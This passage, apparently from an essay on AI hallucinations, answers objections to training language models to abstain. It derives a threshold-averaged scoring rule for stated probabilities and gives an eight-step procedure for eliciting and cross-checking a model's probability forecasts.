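*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) objects that no incentive can work, because a language model can only continue text and has no way to recognize what it doesn't know. Its evidence is an outside fact-checker that blocked false answers. But the checker's success doesn't show that training would fail, and a model that only continues text can still write "I don't know." OpenAI likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. To abstain at the right times, a model needs some information about its own accuracy, and the calibration experiments show that models have some.

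Others doubt that people want such a model. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* warns that it would damage the user experience, and a model that declines half of all questions would annoy many users. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold.

A stated probability answers both complaints, since the user gets a best guess and can decide whether it is good enough. It also tests every threshold at once. Suppose a model states a probability q, and a grader counts its answer whenever q exceeds the threshold and otherwise treats the reply as "I don't know". Put the scores on a scale where a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

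½ × [1 + y − (q − y)²],

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the constant and the halving, this is the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train calibrated models. Benchmarks could therefore ask for a probability with each answer and grade it this way, without choosing a threshold at all.

### Asking for a probability and checking the reply

1. Describe an event that will clearly have happened or not by a given date, and name the source that will settle it. Ask for "the probability that this event happens", because "your confidence" may mean confidence in a "no". Leave out your own guess.

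2. Ask for the base rate, the main evidence on each side with dates and sources, and any market price or published forecast the model has seen. Then ask for its own probability as a number, without an adjustment for what other forecasters might know.

3. If there are several possible outcomes, ask for all of them in one prompt and check that they add up to 100%.

4. In a new conversation, ask for the probability that the event will not happen. If the first reply was 70% and this one is 45%, the second implies 55% for the event. Compare the reasons and look for a fact that only one of the replies used before settling on a number between them.

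5. Check the facts that matter most, especially current values and how much time is left. A wrong date can do more damage than any amount of hedging.

6. Ask again a few times in different words and take the median, but don't extremize just because the replies agree.

7. Apply your own threshold to the number instead of asking the model to apply it. Correct the number first only if you have a record of the same model, prompt and kind of question, preferably with several hundred outcomes. Moon found that a threshold applied outside the model could do worse than the models' own abstentions when the correction came from a different set of questions.

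8. Write down the original number, any correction and, later, the outcome.
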